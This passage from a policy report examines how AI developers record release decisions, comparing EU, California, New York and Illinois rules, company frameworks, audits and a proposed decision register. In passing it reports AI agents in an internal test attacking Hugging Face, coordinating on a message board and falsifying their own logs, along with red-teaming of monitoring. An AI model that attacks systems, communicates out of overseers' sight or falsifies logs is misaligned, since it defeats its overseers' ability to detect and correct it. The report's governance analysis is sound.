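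The 2026 entries would have been easier to write. For 27 June, a responder could have noted in a few lines what the team had found, why the test could continue and what would change that judgement. The entry for the restart would have needed to name a decision owner, record any objections and list unusual behaviour that staff had recently reported in similar tests. Compiling that list might have brought the message board to the leaders' attention before the tests resumed, which would have been the discipline effect at its most useful. It might also have changed nothing, if the leaders had agreed with the on-call staff that the board was harmless. The sighting in May might still have gone unrecorded, because there was no obvious decision to record.

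Other facts became known only because somebody had written informally. Brockman's worry about lying is the clearest example. He was writing to work out his own thoughts, much as Patrick Vallance did in his evening notes during the pandemic, and a formal record of the founders' discussions would probably have contained only the position they agreed on. Sutskever's memo is a less clear example because he wrote it to persuade three directors. But he expected no other readers, and it is very unlikely that he would have described his chief executive that way in board minutes. Neither document is neutral, since Sutskever relied heavily on one colleague's account and Brockman's notes record what he thought at one moment in a long argument.

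No comparable private notes from the 2026 incident have become public. If OpenAI's engineers wrote to one another about what they saw in May, and the messages still exist, California can ask for them in discovery. Future reviewers may find fewer such records, because executives at AI companies now know that a judge may quote from a private notebook eight years later, and some will presumably stop keeping one.

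## What laws and company policies now require AI developers to record

If AI executives keep fewer private notes, later reviewers will depend more on what companies must record. The European Union now has a code of practice for AI developers, three American states have passed laws, and the leading companies have their own policies. These rules generate many records of test results and the conclusions companies drew from them, and the EU code also requires companies to give their reasons. But none of the laws requires a company to name the person who approved a launch or list the options it rejected. Disagreement among staff enters the record mainly through whistleblower channels.

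### Reasons for proceeding under the EU code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risk". The European Commission says there are few such companies. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet those duties, according to the experts who led its drafting (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Companies that don't sign it, such as Meta, which refused in 2025, have to show compliance another way. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reports that the Commission's AI Office could enforce the underlying rules from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for older ones.

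The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a company to write a "Model Report" before it puts a model on the market. The company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and describe how it decided to proceed, including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, which would greatly help later reviewers. Someone judging the GPT-4o launch, for example, would want to know what result would have changed OpenAI's mind, and the code requires companies to answer that question in advance.

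If the AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company may deliver the full report up to 15 working days late. It must still send, without delay, an interim report that includes the reasons for proceeding.

The report must contain every test result relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test so that a reader can check the scoring. The AI Office receives all of this unredacted unless national security law requires redactions.

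The code does less to record who made a decision. It calls for companies to assign responsibility for risk, and suggests that someone such as the head of research own the risks while an executive with no research or product role monitors them. A reader could therefore learn which office was responsible for a risk, but not necessarily who approved a particular launch or whether the monitoring executive agreed.

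Disagreement appears mainly in a list of signs of a healthy risk culture, which includes allowing "clear communication and challenge of decisions". A company could encourage such challenges without recording them, so an employee's doubts may never reach the AI Office. An independent evaluator's doubts should reach it, because if the evaluator has written a report on the model, the company must include that report as far as confidentiality allows, though it need not endorse it.

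The code comes closest to requiring decision records near its end, where it says companies must keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and mitigation so that they can show them to the AI Office on request. Companies need not keep the information in one place and may compile it when the AI Office asks. If the AI Office asks in 2028 about a choice made in 2026, whoever compiles the answer will know how things turned out, like the students in Fischhoff's experiments. Emails from 2026 would still be good evidence, but a summary written in 2028 would be much weaker.

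The ten-year retention period clearly covers descriptions of the model, its tests and its safeguards, but less clearly covers the key decisions. Samwald and colleagues explain that waiting is risky because, by the time a company notices a serious incident, the relevant information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented". They were writing about incidents, but the same risk applies to information about decisions.

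### Three state laws with similar wording

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed amendments to the RAISE Act in March 2026, and the act takes effect in January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. All three laws place their heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ computing operations.

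The central provisions are nearly identical in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (reproduced by Public.Law), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A developer must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outsiders were involved. The New York and Illinois texts define catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by a largely unsupervised model, or a model escaping control.

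The framework has to describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. This tells the public the intended procedure, but not how the company made any particular decision. A company has 30 days to publish a justification when it makes a material change to the framework, but it doesn't have to publish one for any other decision, including a launch.

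The retention rule is also narrow. Developers may black out trade secrets and security details in the documents they publish, but must keep the blacked-out information for five years. The rule would not cover a memo urging the chief executive to delay a launch unless the company had put the memo's contents in a published document.

New York's original act would have gone further by requiring a safety protocol that named the senior staff responsible for compliance, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The state's attorney general could have read the unredacted protocol, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Developers would also have had to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and keep those records for five years after withdrawing the model. The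 amendments replaced the protocol with a California-style framework and dropped the duty to record tests. The state's financial regulator, which now oversees the act, can make further rules and might restore some of these requirements.

### The Illinois audits

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From January 2028, each must hire an auditor every year. The auditor may see all the material reasonably needed for the audit, but the company can insist that the auditor read it on the premises and take no notes.

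The audit report must describe any material departure from the law's requirements and explain the rationale for it. It would therefore give reasons if a company launched a model in breach of its own framework, but it might not mention a launch that followed the framework and went ahead despite strong objections. The auditor must also assess whether senior staff have real authority over compliance. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must list everyone who worked on the audit but need not identify who approved a launch.

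The company keeps the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. The public and the state receive a redacted copy, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted one. The act exempts any unredacted copy that officials hold from freedom-of-information requests, so the legislature evidently thought they might obtain one some other way, perhaps through an investigation.

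| | Evidence | Reasons | Decision owner | Dissent | Retention | Who may read the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Relevant test results, with samples | Why the risk is acceptable, what would change that, how the company decided | Roles, but not who made each decision | No duty to record it | 10 years for technical documents, 5 for incidents | AI Office in full; public may get a summary |
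| California | Summaries of risk assessments | Only for changes to the framework | Not required | Anonymous staff reports go to officers and directors | 5 years for redacted material | Public, with redactions; state gets summaries on internal use |
| New York | Summaries of risk assessments | Only for changes to the framework | Not required | No duty to record it | 5 years for redacted material | Public, with redactions; state gets summaries on internal use |
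| Illinois | Summaries of risk assessments, plus a yearly audit | For changes to the framework and for breaches the auditor finds | Auditor assesses senior staff's authority | Anonymous staff reports go to officers and directors | 5 years for redacted material; longer for audit reports | Auditor in full; public and state with redactions |

### Anonymous concerns that reach the board

The entries for dissent in California and Illinois come from their whistleblower rules. California's Labor Code requires a large developer to give its safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. The developer must update the person who raised a concern each month on the investigation and the company's response. At least once a quarter, it must share the concerns and its responses with its officers and directors. Illinois adopted the same procedure almost word for word.

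If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share the concern with that person. This partly helps an employee in Ilya Sutskever's position, who wanted the directors to read his accusations before the chief executive did. But the company still runs the channel, and the other officers who read the complaint may owe their jobs to the person accused.

In California, a judge deciding whether to stop a company from retaliating while a case is under way must consider how the retaliation might deter other employees from speaking up. Once the employee shows that speaking up contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. From 2027, the state's attorney general will publish an anonymised yearly report on the concerns employees bring to the state, according to Public.Law's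 *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*.

These protections are valuable, but employees can use the internal channel only if they believe in good faith that the company is breaking the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. An expert tester's sense that a model "feels slightly off" would fall far short of that threshold. The channel is also too slow to serve as a decision record, because directors might not read a concern until nearly three months after the launch it was about. And the rules do not require the company to keep the complaint or its reply for any set period.

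New York's final act has no equivalent. It leaves out whistleblower protections altogether, MultiState report, along with outside audits.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

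Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) gives the same date. The contents of those standards are still unknown. They could require someone to sign for each launch and answer objections in writing, or only require every company to have a committee.

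It is also unclear who will check the auditors' work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees this as a loophole in the accord's plan for independent assessments. The concern is reasonable, although Desai's firm sells accredited assessments of this kind and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the accord binding. Until the accord is binding, a company that ignored a record-keeping standard would risk embarrassment more than a fine.

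### What the companies promise in their own policies

The state laws require a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, which can turn a company's promise into a legal duty. Under the New York and Illinois acts, the penalty for a breach is up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. If a company promised in its framework to send written objections to the board, it would have to send them. Its lawyers may therefore prefer to promise less. Anthropic publishes a separate compliance document for California, which keeps its legal obligations apart from the voluntary commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

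The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework separates advice from decisions. Staff write reports on what a model can do and how well the safeguards work. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or a designee, then decides and may accept any remaining risk. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

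OpenAI promises to document the reports its advisory group receives and the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. This commits OpenAI to recording reasons, but only the advisers' reasons. If the chief executive overruled them, the file would contain more of the reasoning behind the advice than behind the decision. It might also omit a split within the group, since the group can give its reasoning without mentioning that some members disagreed.

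Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, relies on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model's risks are acceptable. When a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model. That revision extended these reviews to some large-scale uses inside the company. A corporate governance body decides whether the case is good enough. A safety case preserves evidence and reasons well, but it is written to support one conclusion, and the framework doesn't require anyone to write the opposing case.

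Anthropic has come closest to requiring decision-makers to report disagreement to the people who oversee them. Under the May 2025 version of its policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient, after asking for comments from inside and outside the company. Before going ahead, they had to send their decision, the report behind it and the comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors. Directors could therefore compare the decision with any objections while there was still time to intervene.

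Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its main public document is now a Risk Report, due every three to six months, which explains how dangerous the company thinks its models are and why. The report gives outsiders a much fuller argument than they had before, but it is less tied to any single decision because it covers several models and months of work. Colleagues still send the officer comments first, as they did for Claude Mythos Preview, but the public report leaves them out.

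None of these policies prevents somebody from bypassing the review procedure. Sam Altman allegedly claimed that GPT-4 Turbo didn't need the safety board's review. A rule that requires reviewers to record their reasoning produces no record if a model skips review, unless the company must also record each exemption.

### Models that stay inside the company

All three state laws require large developers to send officials summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using models in-house. A rule that applied only to releases would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, because they were being tested internally.

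In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out that neither California's law nor the EU code specifies what companies should disclose about the models they deploy internally. They suggest questions about the models' capabilities and uses, the safeguards, and the company's governance. These include how long the models work without a human steering them, what share of changes to the training process an expert reviews, and whether the company has tried to fool its own monitoring. Companies would answer every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. They would publish a summary and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators.

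Outsiders would learn far more from the answers than they know now, but the list has no question about who approved an internal use, on what grounds, or whether anyone objected. The closest question is about which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it plans to respond to them. Charnock and colleagues rank it among the four most important. If OpenAI had answered it before June 2026, a reviewer could have compared the plan with what staff did when they found agents using a message board.

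The paper also raises the concern that the chilling effect could apply to whole companies, since a developer that has to publish what it learns about its own governance may avoid looking too closely. Confidential reviews would reduce that temptation. Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead anyway, because regulators could later hold their written statements against them. This seems optimistic because, as they acknowledge, outsiders can't easily check a report without access to the models, and a company can mislead by choosing what to include without writing anything false.

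On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the hacking test did not need to stop. That advice is a good test of the existing rules. SB 53 was already in force, but the duty to send summaries applies only to assessments of catastrophic risk that a company has made. If staff treated the message board as an ordinary security alert, there was no such assessment to summarise. The duty to report incidents would probably not have helped that day either. The New York and Illinois texts define a "critical safety incident" as one that involves death, injury or a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether the message board qualifies.

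The EU code would be more useful after the attack. A company that learns its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach must normally report within five days, set out the chain of events, and keep the documentation for at least five years. It must also analyse the root cause, but the code defines this largely in terms of what the model produced and which safeguards failed. The advice to continue would appear only if OpenAI regarded it as part of the chain of events. It might also count as a key decision, in which case OpenAI would have to be able to produce some record of it. That is probably the best chance any current rule offers of preserving the advice, and it depends on the company recognising afterwards that the advice mattered.

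### Outside readers

Some evaluators now work inside AI companies, where they can read material that no law requires the companies to publish. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six people from METR would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. It can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. The comparison somewhat overstates METR's position, since bank examiners have legal powers and METR's staff are there because Anthropic agreed to it.

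OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each agrees a scope with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. The scope may matter more than the redactions, as it did in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, whose scope left out the events of May.

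Companies can also cooperate. Charnock and colleagues describe the first assessment of internal risks to cover several developers, for which METR examined the strongest in-house models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Separately, METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. Both exercises produced good evidence about models and safeguards, but the evaluators would need to read different files to learn how managers decided what to do about that evidence.

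METR's review of an Anthropic Risk Report, published on 20 October 2026, shows how much readers gain from seeing the full material. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (pursuing goals their developers did not intend). METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

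METR's doubt came partly from examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These examples suggested that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence implied. The public can read METR's opinion of the examples but can't see them to form its own, and without METR it would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

If Anthropic's file had contained only the two conclusions, it would have shown that both sides rated the risk as low, but not why. The reasons matter more for the next decision, because good safeguards might keep working as models improve, whereas a limit on what the models can do will not last. METR could record its reasons because Anthropic had no veto over the report. An employee with the same view would have had to rely on the comments sent to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or on an anonymous channel meant for specific and substantial dangers.

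## Proposals for a decision register at AI companies

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a decision register, a running collection of decision records. Their proposal is the fullest of its kind. The register would cover both a release and the choices that lead up to it. They also want employees to be able to record their disagreement, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's report.

### Five entries in each record

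The company would write four entries before it acts and add the fifth once it knows the result.

| Entry | What the supervisor reads | What the public reads |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The evidence and who supplied it | Nothing |
| Challenge | Who objected beforehand and what they said | Whether anyone objected |
| Decider | Who decided | Who owned the decision |
| Reversibility | Whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision | Nothing |
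| Outcome | What happened afterwards | What happened afterwards |

The public would also learn that the record exists. A government could classify the contents of a record about a military system, but not its existence. Anyone who withholds something from the summary would have to give a reason and say how long it will be withheld.

The register would protect people who give warnings by showing their names only to the supervisor, and expose anyone who overrides a warning by recording their name. The decision owner must be senior enough for naming them to matter, and the company must not be able to erase the record by replacing them. Rosenbacke and colleagues say they want to stop committees from obscuring who is responsible for a decision, without making one person take the blame for a whole institution's failure.

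Hiding names from the public does little to protect an employee who is afraid of their manager, because the decision owner has to answer the objection in writing and will often know who made it. The proposal therefore requires that the challenger's pay and promotion not depend on the decision going through. It also borrows a rule from Toyota, where any worker could stop the production line by pulling a cord and could not be punished for it. The pay condition would be hard to meet at an AI company whose staff own shares.

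None of the five entries covers the decision owner's reasons. The owner has to give reasons only when replying to a warning, so an unchallenged decision could enter the register without any explanation. The advice of 27 June 2026 to let OpenAI's hacking test continue may have been one such decision. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) sets out ten questions that a decision record must answer, and several would fill this gap, including which rule the decider applied, what the decision does not establish, and what must stay true for it to hold. For example, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a few partners for cyber defence, a good record would have stated that this did not clear the model for general release.

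A serious accident, or a credible sign that the process had failed, would trigger a public review. The reviewers would judge how the owner made the decision, not its outcome, so an owner could use the record to defend a reasonable decision even after a disaster. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that people judged by outcomes will behave like a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. But accidents are easier to notice than bad processes, so most reviews would probably still begin with a bad outcome.

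The proposal describes two ways in which a partly implemented register could fail. In one, the record has no consequences, and the owner's name becomes "decoration". In the other, the company logs a real objection only after the decision. To reveal both failures, the proposal calls for each company to publish how many decisions it recorded, how many were challenged, how many changed after a challenge and how many were stopped. It describes the number that changed as the most informative. If a company reported 40 challenges and no changes, outsiders would have good reason to question whether the challenges served any purpose. However, a company could inflate the number of changes by inviting objections that it was happy to accept.

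### A register of AI agents

An AI agent can keep carrying out an instruction long after the person who gave it has moved on. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore give every agent its own entry in the register, with a named owner and a one-line purpose written by that owner. The agent would get only the permissions that the purpose requires, and it would stop on a fixed date unless somebody renewed it. The system that monitors the agent would log the agent's actions, because OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own logs in July 2026.

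In a 2026 survey, 82% of organisations reported discovering unapproved agents, and just a fifth had a set procedure for taking old agents out of service. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, and the paper that cites it calls the figures rough.

The expiry date may be the most useful idea in the proposal, because it requires somebody to decide whether to continue. It would matter most for models that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that public scrutiny often pushes companies to fix problems in released systems, whereas outsiders have nothing to react to when a system is used internally. The expiry date would have helped less in the July attack, because a test can go wrong well before anyone has to renew it.

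### Who would hold the full record

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three steps. A company can take the first step alone by recording its decisions and publishing the summaries. The second is a contract that gives an outside supervisor employee-level access and the authority to halt certain actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability. Companies would pay into a common fund, so that no company paid its own supervisor. The third step is a law.

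The full record is meant for a supervisor who does not exist yet. If a company started a register now, it could publish summaries, but its own managers would hold the evidence and the challengers' names. The METR staff now working inside Anthropic come closest to being such a supervisor. They could perhaps hold the confidential records, but they have no power to stop anything.

The authors argue for the register mostly by analogy. They list fifty older safeguards, including the auditor, the andon cord at Toyota and the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, who argued against candidates for sainthood. They call these illustrations and acknowledge that no theory they cite shows that their measures will work. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions.

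### Safety cases and liability

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the justification of deployment decisions (documenting and validating the reasons for going ahead) as one of the field's open problems. Several other proposals would partly address it.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, but both wanted more openness. They proposed four measures in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). Under three of these, companies would announce when a model in development first reached a major new capability, publish the goals and principles they train models to follow, and publish redacted safety cases, including those for models they have not released. Regulators would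 not have to approve the safety cases, which would be published so that scientists and the public could find mistakes in the argument.

Publishing safety cases would put much of the evidence and reasoning on record, perhaps early enough for an outsider's objection to matter. But a safety case does not identify who accepted it or who inside the company thought it was weak. Ball and Kokotajlo's fourth measure, whistleblower protection, would cover internal critics who report violations of the law or extreme risks, but it would not help a tester with a modest doubt.

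*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the threat of lawsuits to encourage documentation. It recommends that the voluntary AI risk management guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) call for records of "risk trade-off decisions and their rationale". It also recommends that companies write a safety case for each major release, covering unexpected abilities discovered during training. A trade-off record could be franker than a safety case because the company would have to say what it gave up. The paper does not recommend naming the decision owner or recording dissent.

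Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already carry some legal force in the United States. In a 1932 case, a court found that a tugboat's owner had failed to take reasonable care because the boat lacked a working radio receiver, even though most tugboats lacked one too. A receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost. A court might likewise hold an AI company negligent for ignoring the NIST guide, even if its competitors also ignored it.

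That would give company lawyers a reason to want records, which they now have reason to fear because of discovery. The paper proposes capping the liability of developers certified by a federal body, much as the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the nuclear industry pays after an accident. It acknowledges that a liability cap would not limit the harm itself. If an AI accident cost more than the cap, the victims or the state would bear the rest.

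### What auditors could read

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors check whole companies as well as individual models. It describes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, an auditor spends a few weeks on one system and takes much of what the company says on trust. The paper recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors at this level spend months on the work. They read decision records, release checklists and logs of concerns that staff passed up to managers, then interview staff to find out whether practice matches policy.

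At the third level, auditors would review training runs, deployments and exceptions to safety rules as they happened. They would also have continuous access to internal communications about safety, which could reveal a pre-meeting missing from the official record. In January 2026 the paper said this level might become feasible in early 2027 if companies and funders invested soon. The fourth level is meant to catch deliberate deception and would require surprise inspections, among other things.

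Auditors can examine a company's records only if the company has kept them. Brundage and colleagues do not specify what a decision record must contain, so an auditor at a company with thin records would have to rely on interviews, which are subject to faulty memory and hindsight. They say that if a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw adverse inferences, as courts sometimes do about missing evidence. But this would not penalise a company for failing to write a record in the first place.

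A company could also employ its own auditors, who would report to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes that they check that the right people make decisions with the right information. A deployment that went ahead without a required safety sign-off, for example, could trigger an unscheduled review, which could report within six to eight weeks. Such a review could have established whether anyone had really excused GPT-4 Turbo from going before OpenAI's safety board. Outsiders may doubt that in-house auditors are independent, so the paper suggests bringing in external specialists for some of the work.

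### How record-keeping changes an organisation

Chappidi and colleagues doubt an assumption behind all these proposals, that people will behave much as before once their actions are recorded. They build on Philip Agre's 1993 argument that organisations rearrange work so that computers can track it, and that workers then adapt to the tracking. In their example, companies check office attendance by counting how often staff tap in with a badge. Some employees tapped in and left, a practice known as coffee badging, and Amazon responded by requiring a visit of at least two hours. They use the term "accountability capture" for the equivalent process in which an organisation reshapes its work to produce records for people who will hold it to account.

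To see how this happens in practice, they recruited 400 people with software development experience through Prolific, an online survey platform. They invited those who said they had worked with or managed algorithmic systems to take a longer survey, until they had 100 responses. The respondents came from 21 countries, and most had five years' experience or less. They worked in many industries, and their organisations used algorithms for tasks such as hiring, purchasing and logistics.

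Of the 100 respondents, 58 said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those thought the change was positive. Twenty-two said that employees had changed their behaviour, and several said that colleagues had become more careful about what they documented. But 23 said that employees had resisted record-keeping or tried to evade it. One had seen people alter large amounts of data to meet their performance targets and change it back "after audits are done".

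Forty-seven respondents said their organisations used records to monitor or improve staff performance, which is perhaps the most worrying result for a decision register. Some mentioned colleagues who became depressed or less active, and one spoke of an "Orwellian feeling". Only 18 said they were concerned about the reuse of recorded data. Without limits on how a register may be used, a company could easily start one for safety and later consult it when deciding on promotions.

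We can't estimate from the survey how often staff at a frontier AI developer would evade a register. A respondent who reported evasion might have had one colleague in mind or a hundred, and most of the records were logs, customer details and system documents, which are less personal than an objection to a manager's plan. But the results suggest that the discipline effect and evasion can occur together, even in the same office. A company might then have more careful entries from some staff and invented ones from others, with no obvious way to tell them apart.

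### Cost and delay

Writing a decision record takes staff time, but having outsiders check it probably costs more. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit at their lowest level would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and one at the second level $1 million or more. The upper two levels could cost several million dollars a year. For a developer above California's revenue threshold of $500 million, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller developers would find audits harder to afford. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest shared supervisors and lighter rules for less capable systems, but admit that these would reduce smaller developers' disadvantage, not eliminate it.

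Delay is a more serious objection because recording duties tend to accumulate. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) argues that American agencies face a "scrutability tax" of delay, cost and defensive documentation, because each generation of reformers has added requirements to give reasons and keep records. The government recently took three years to change a single number, the limit on fine particles in the air. Officials had to process 700,000 comments, and they wrote a 200-page introduction to the rule even though its explanation was supposed to be concise.

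Agencies have to invite public comments before they make a rule, and they write partly for the people who will sue them over it. A company required to keep a decision record could write two pages and launch the same afternoon, since nobody would need to approve the record. The comparison with agencies would be closer if anyone who disliked a launch could sue over the quality of the record. Caputo would still keep records, and proposes a standard file on each AI system an agency uses. He argues that agencies could often reuse one evaluation of a system across many decisions. AI developers could save time in the same way by citing one test report in several records.

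Kierans and colleagues concede that documentation may slow early development, but argue that it allowed the aviation industry to keep innovating by reducing legal uncertainty. Some delay would also be a sign that the register was working. If a tester raises a serious doubt the day before a launch, the company should need time to answer it.

### Security

A register would collect descriptions of a company's weaknesses in one place, which would make it attractive to thieves and rivals. One respondent to the survey by Chappidi and colleagues feared that leaked records would help competitors. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that even a public list of who holds which power shows outsiders whom to pressure.

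The usual proposal for protecting sensitive material is to control access. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and Gomez and colleagues would let a company restrict its most sensitive material to its own audit staff. Putting less in the record would also help. Brandes proposes that the record cite evidence without copying it, so someone who stole the register would learn that a model had failed a certain test but not how to make it fail. The thief could still read the objections, some of which would describe weaknesses quite precisely.

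### Full forms and empty answers

A company can also fill in every entry and record almost nothing of substance. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, even though procedures were formally correct. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had documented risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but was hacked through known software flaws it had not fixed.

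Brandes tested which defects in decision records software can detect. Brandes made 164 copies of three invented records, put one defect in each copy, and ran them through a standard check of their structure. The check rejected all 51 copies that were missing a required part and accepted the other 113. It also accepted a record in which the claim, the rule and the scope of the decision were all blank. Stricter checks caught the planted defects, as Brandes had designed them to, but no automatic check can tell that a complete and consistent record is false.

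Real records can be just as uninformative. When online platforms in the European Union restrict a user's post or account, they are legally required to give a statement of clear and specific reasons. Brandes examined 25 of these statements from a public database, each from a different platform, and found that 18 contained no written explanation of why the item broke the rule. Most supplied little more than a category. The sample is small, and a language model did the coding, which Brandes then checked.

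Late entries are equally hard to catch. Software can flag a record dated more than a day after the decision, but the company supplies the date. According to Brandes, readers can establish whether a record is true only by checking the evidence it cites or a second record by someone the decider does not control. An employee's objection could serve as that second record if the employee sent it straight to the supervisor, who would date it on arrival. The supervisor could then ask first about entries where the company's version of the objection was milder or dated earlier than the supervisor's copy.

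## Designing a recording duty from the precedents

Anyone drafting a recording duty for AI developers must decide, among other things, whether objections should go straight to a supervisor. The older duties are the best guide to the drawbacks of each choice.

| | Fed transcripts | US presidential records | US cockpit recordings | US brokers' messages | Delaware board minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
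| Trigger | A committee meeting | Official business | Electrical power | A message about business | A board meeting |
| Content | What each person said | Papers and messages, plus "adequate" documentation | The latest 2 or 25 hours of sound | The messages themselves | A summary, often brief |
| First custodian | The committee's own staff | The president | The airline | The firm | The company |
| Release delay | About 5 years | 5 years after the president leaves, up to 12 for confidential advice | Relevant transcript during the investigation; audio stays closed | None for the regulator; no general release | None for shareholders with a proper reason |
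| Use limit | None | None, though privilege may block access | No FAA penalties; courts follow a special procedure | None | Company may restrict use |
| Penalty for a missing record | None | Discipline for staff who misuse private accounts | The FAA answered a 2024 loss with guidance | Fines, up to $50 million in one 2024 sweep | A judge may infer that the board never discussed the subject |
| Usual evasion | Private talks beforehand | Disappearing messages | Leaving the recorder running | Personal phones | Oral briefings, thin minutes |

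In all five cases, an insider holds the record first, including in the days after a mistake, when insiders have the most reason to get rid of it. None of the five cases requires the person in charge to answer an objection. The American rule for chemical plants comes closer to requiring this.

People evade a recording duty by avoiding whatever triggers it. Rules about meetings encourage people to talk beforehand, and rules about messages encourage phone calls. A duty on AI developers would be harder to evade if it were triggered by the act itself, such as releasing a model to customers or starting a large training run. These acts leave traces in computer logs whether or not anyone held a meeting, so a supervisor could compare them with the decision records and ask about any gaps. A decision to continue leaves no trace, so permission to deploy or train a model needs an expiry date.

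The five duties differ most in how they get people to comply. The Fed and the aviation authorities get people to speak frankly by delaying publication of the record or restricting its use, and they almost never punish anyone for gaps in it. The brokers' rule carries the heaviest fines, but the messages it yields weren't written to explain decisions. Large fines can't make engineers record their doubts, though they can probably make a company file something.

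### An invented release decision

Suppose a developer called Brindle wants to release Brindle 5, a model that carries out long tasks on customers' computers. (The company, people and figures are all invented.) Under its safety framework, Brindle may not release a model that uses login details without permission in more than 2% of test runs.

On Tuesday 2 March 2027 the evaluation team reports six such runs out of 400, or 1.5%. That is within the limit, but with so few failures the true rate could plausibly be between 0.7% and 3.2%. If the true rate is 1.5%, the team would need more than 3,000 runs, or about three weeks' work, to be reasonably sure it is below 2%.

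On Wednesday Tomasz Wrona, an engineer on the team, sends an objection to Brindle's outside custodian. The custodian dates it and forwards the text without Wrona's name. On Thursday the decision owner, Gail Ferrant, writes a reply and approves the release. Brindle seals the record that evening and launches the model on Monday 8 March.

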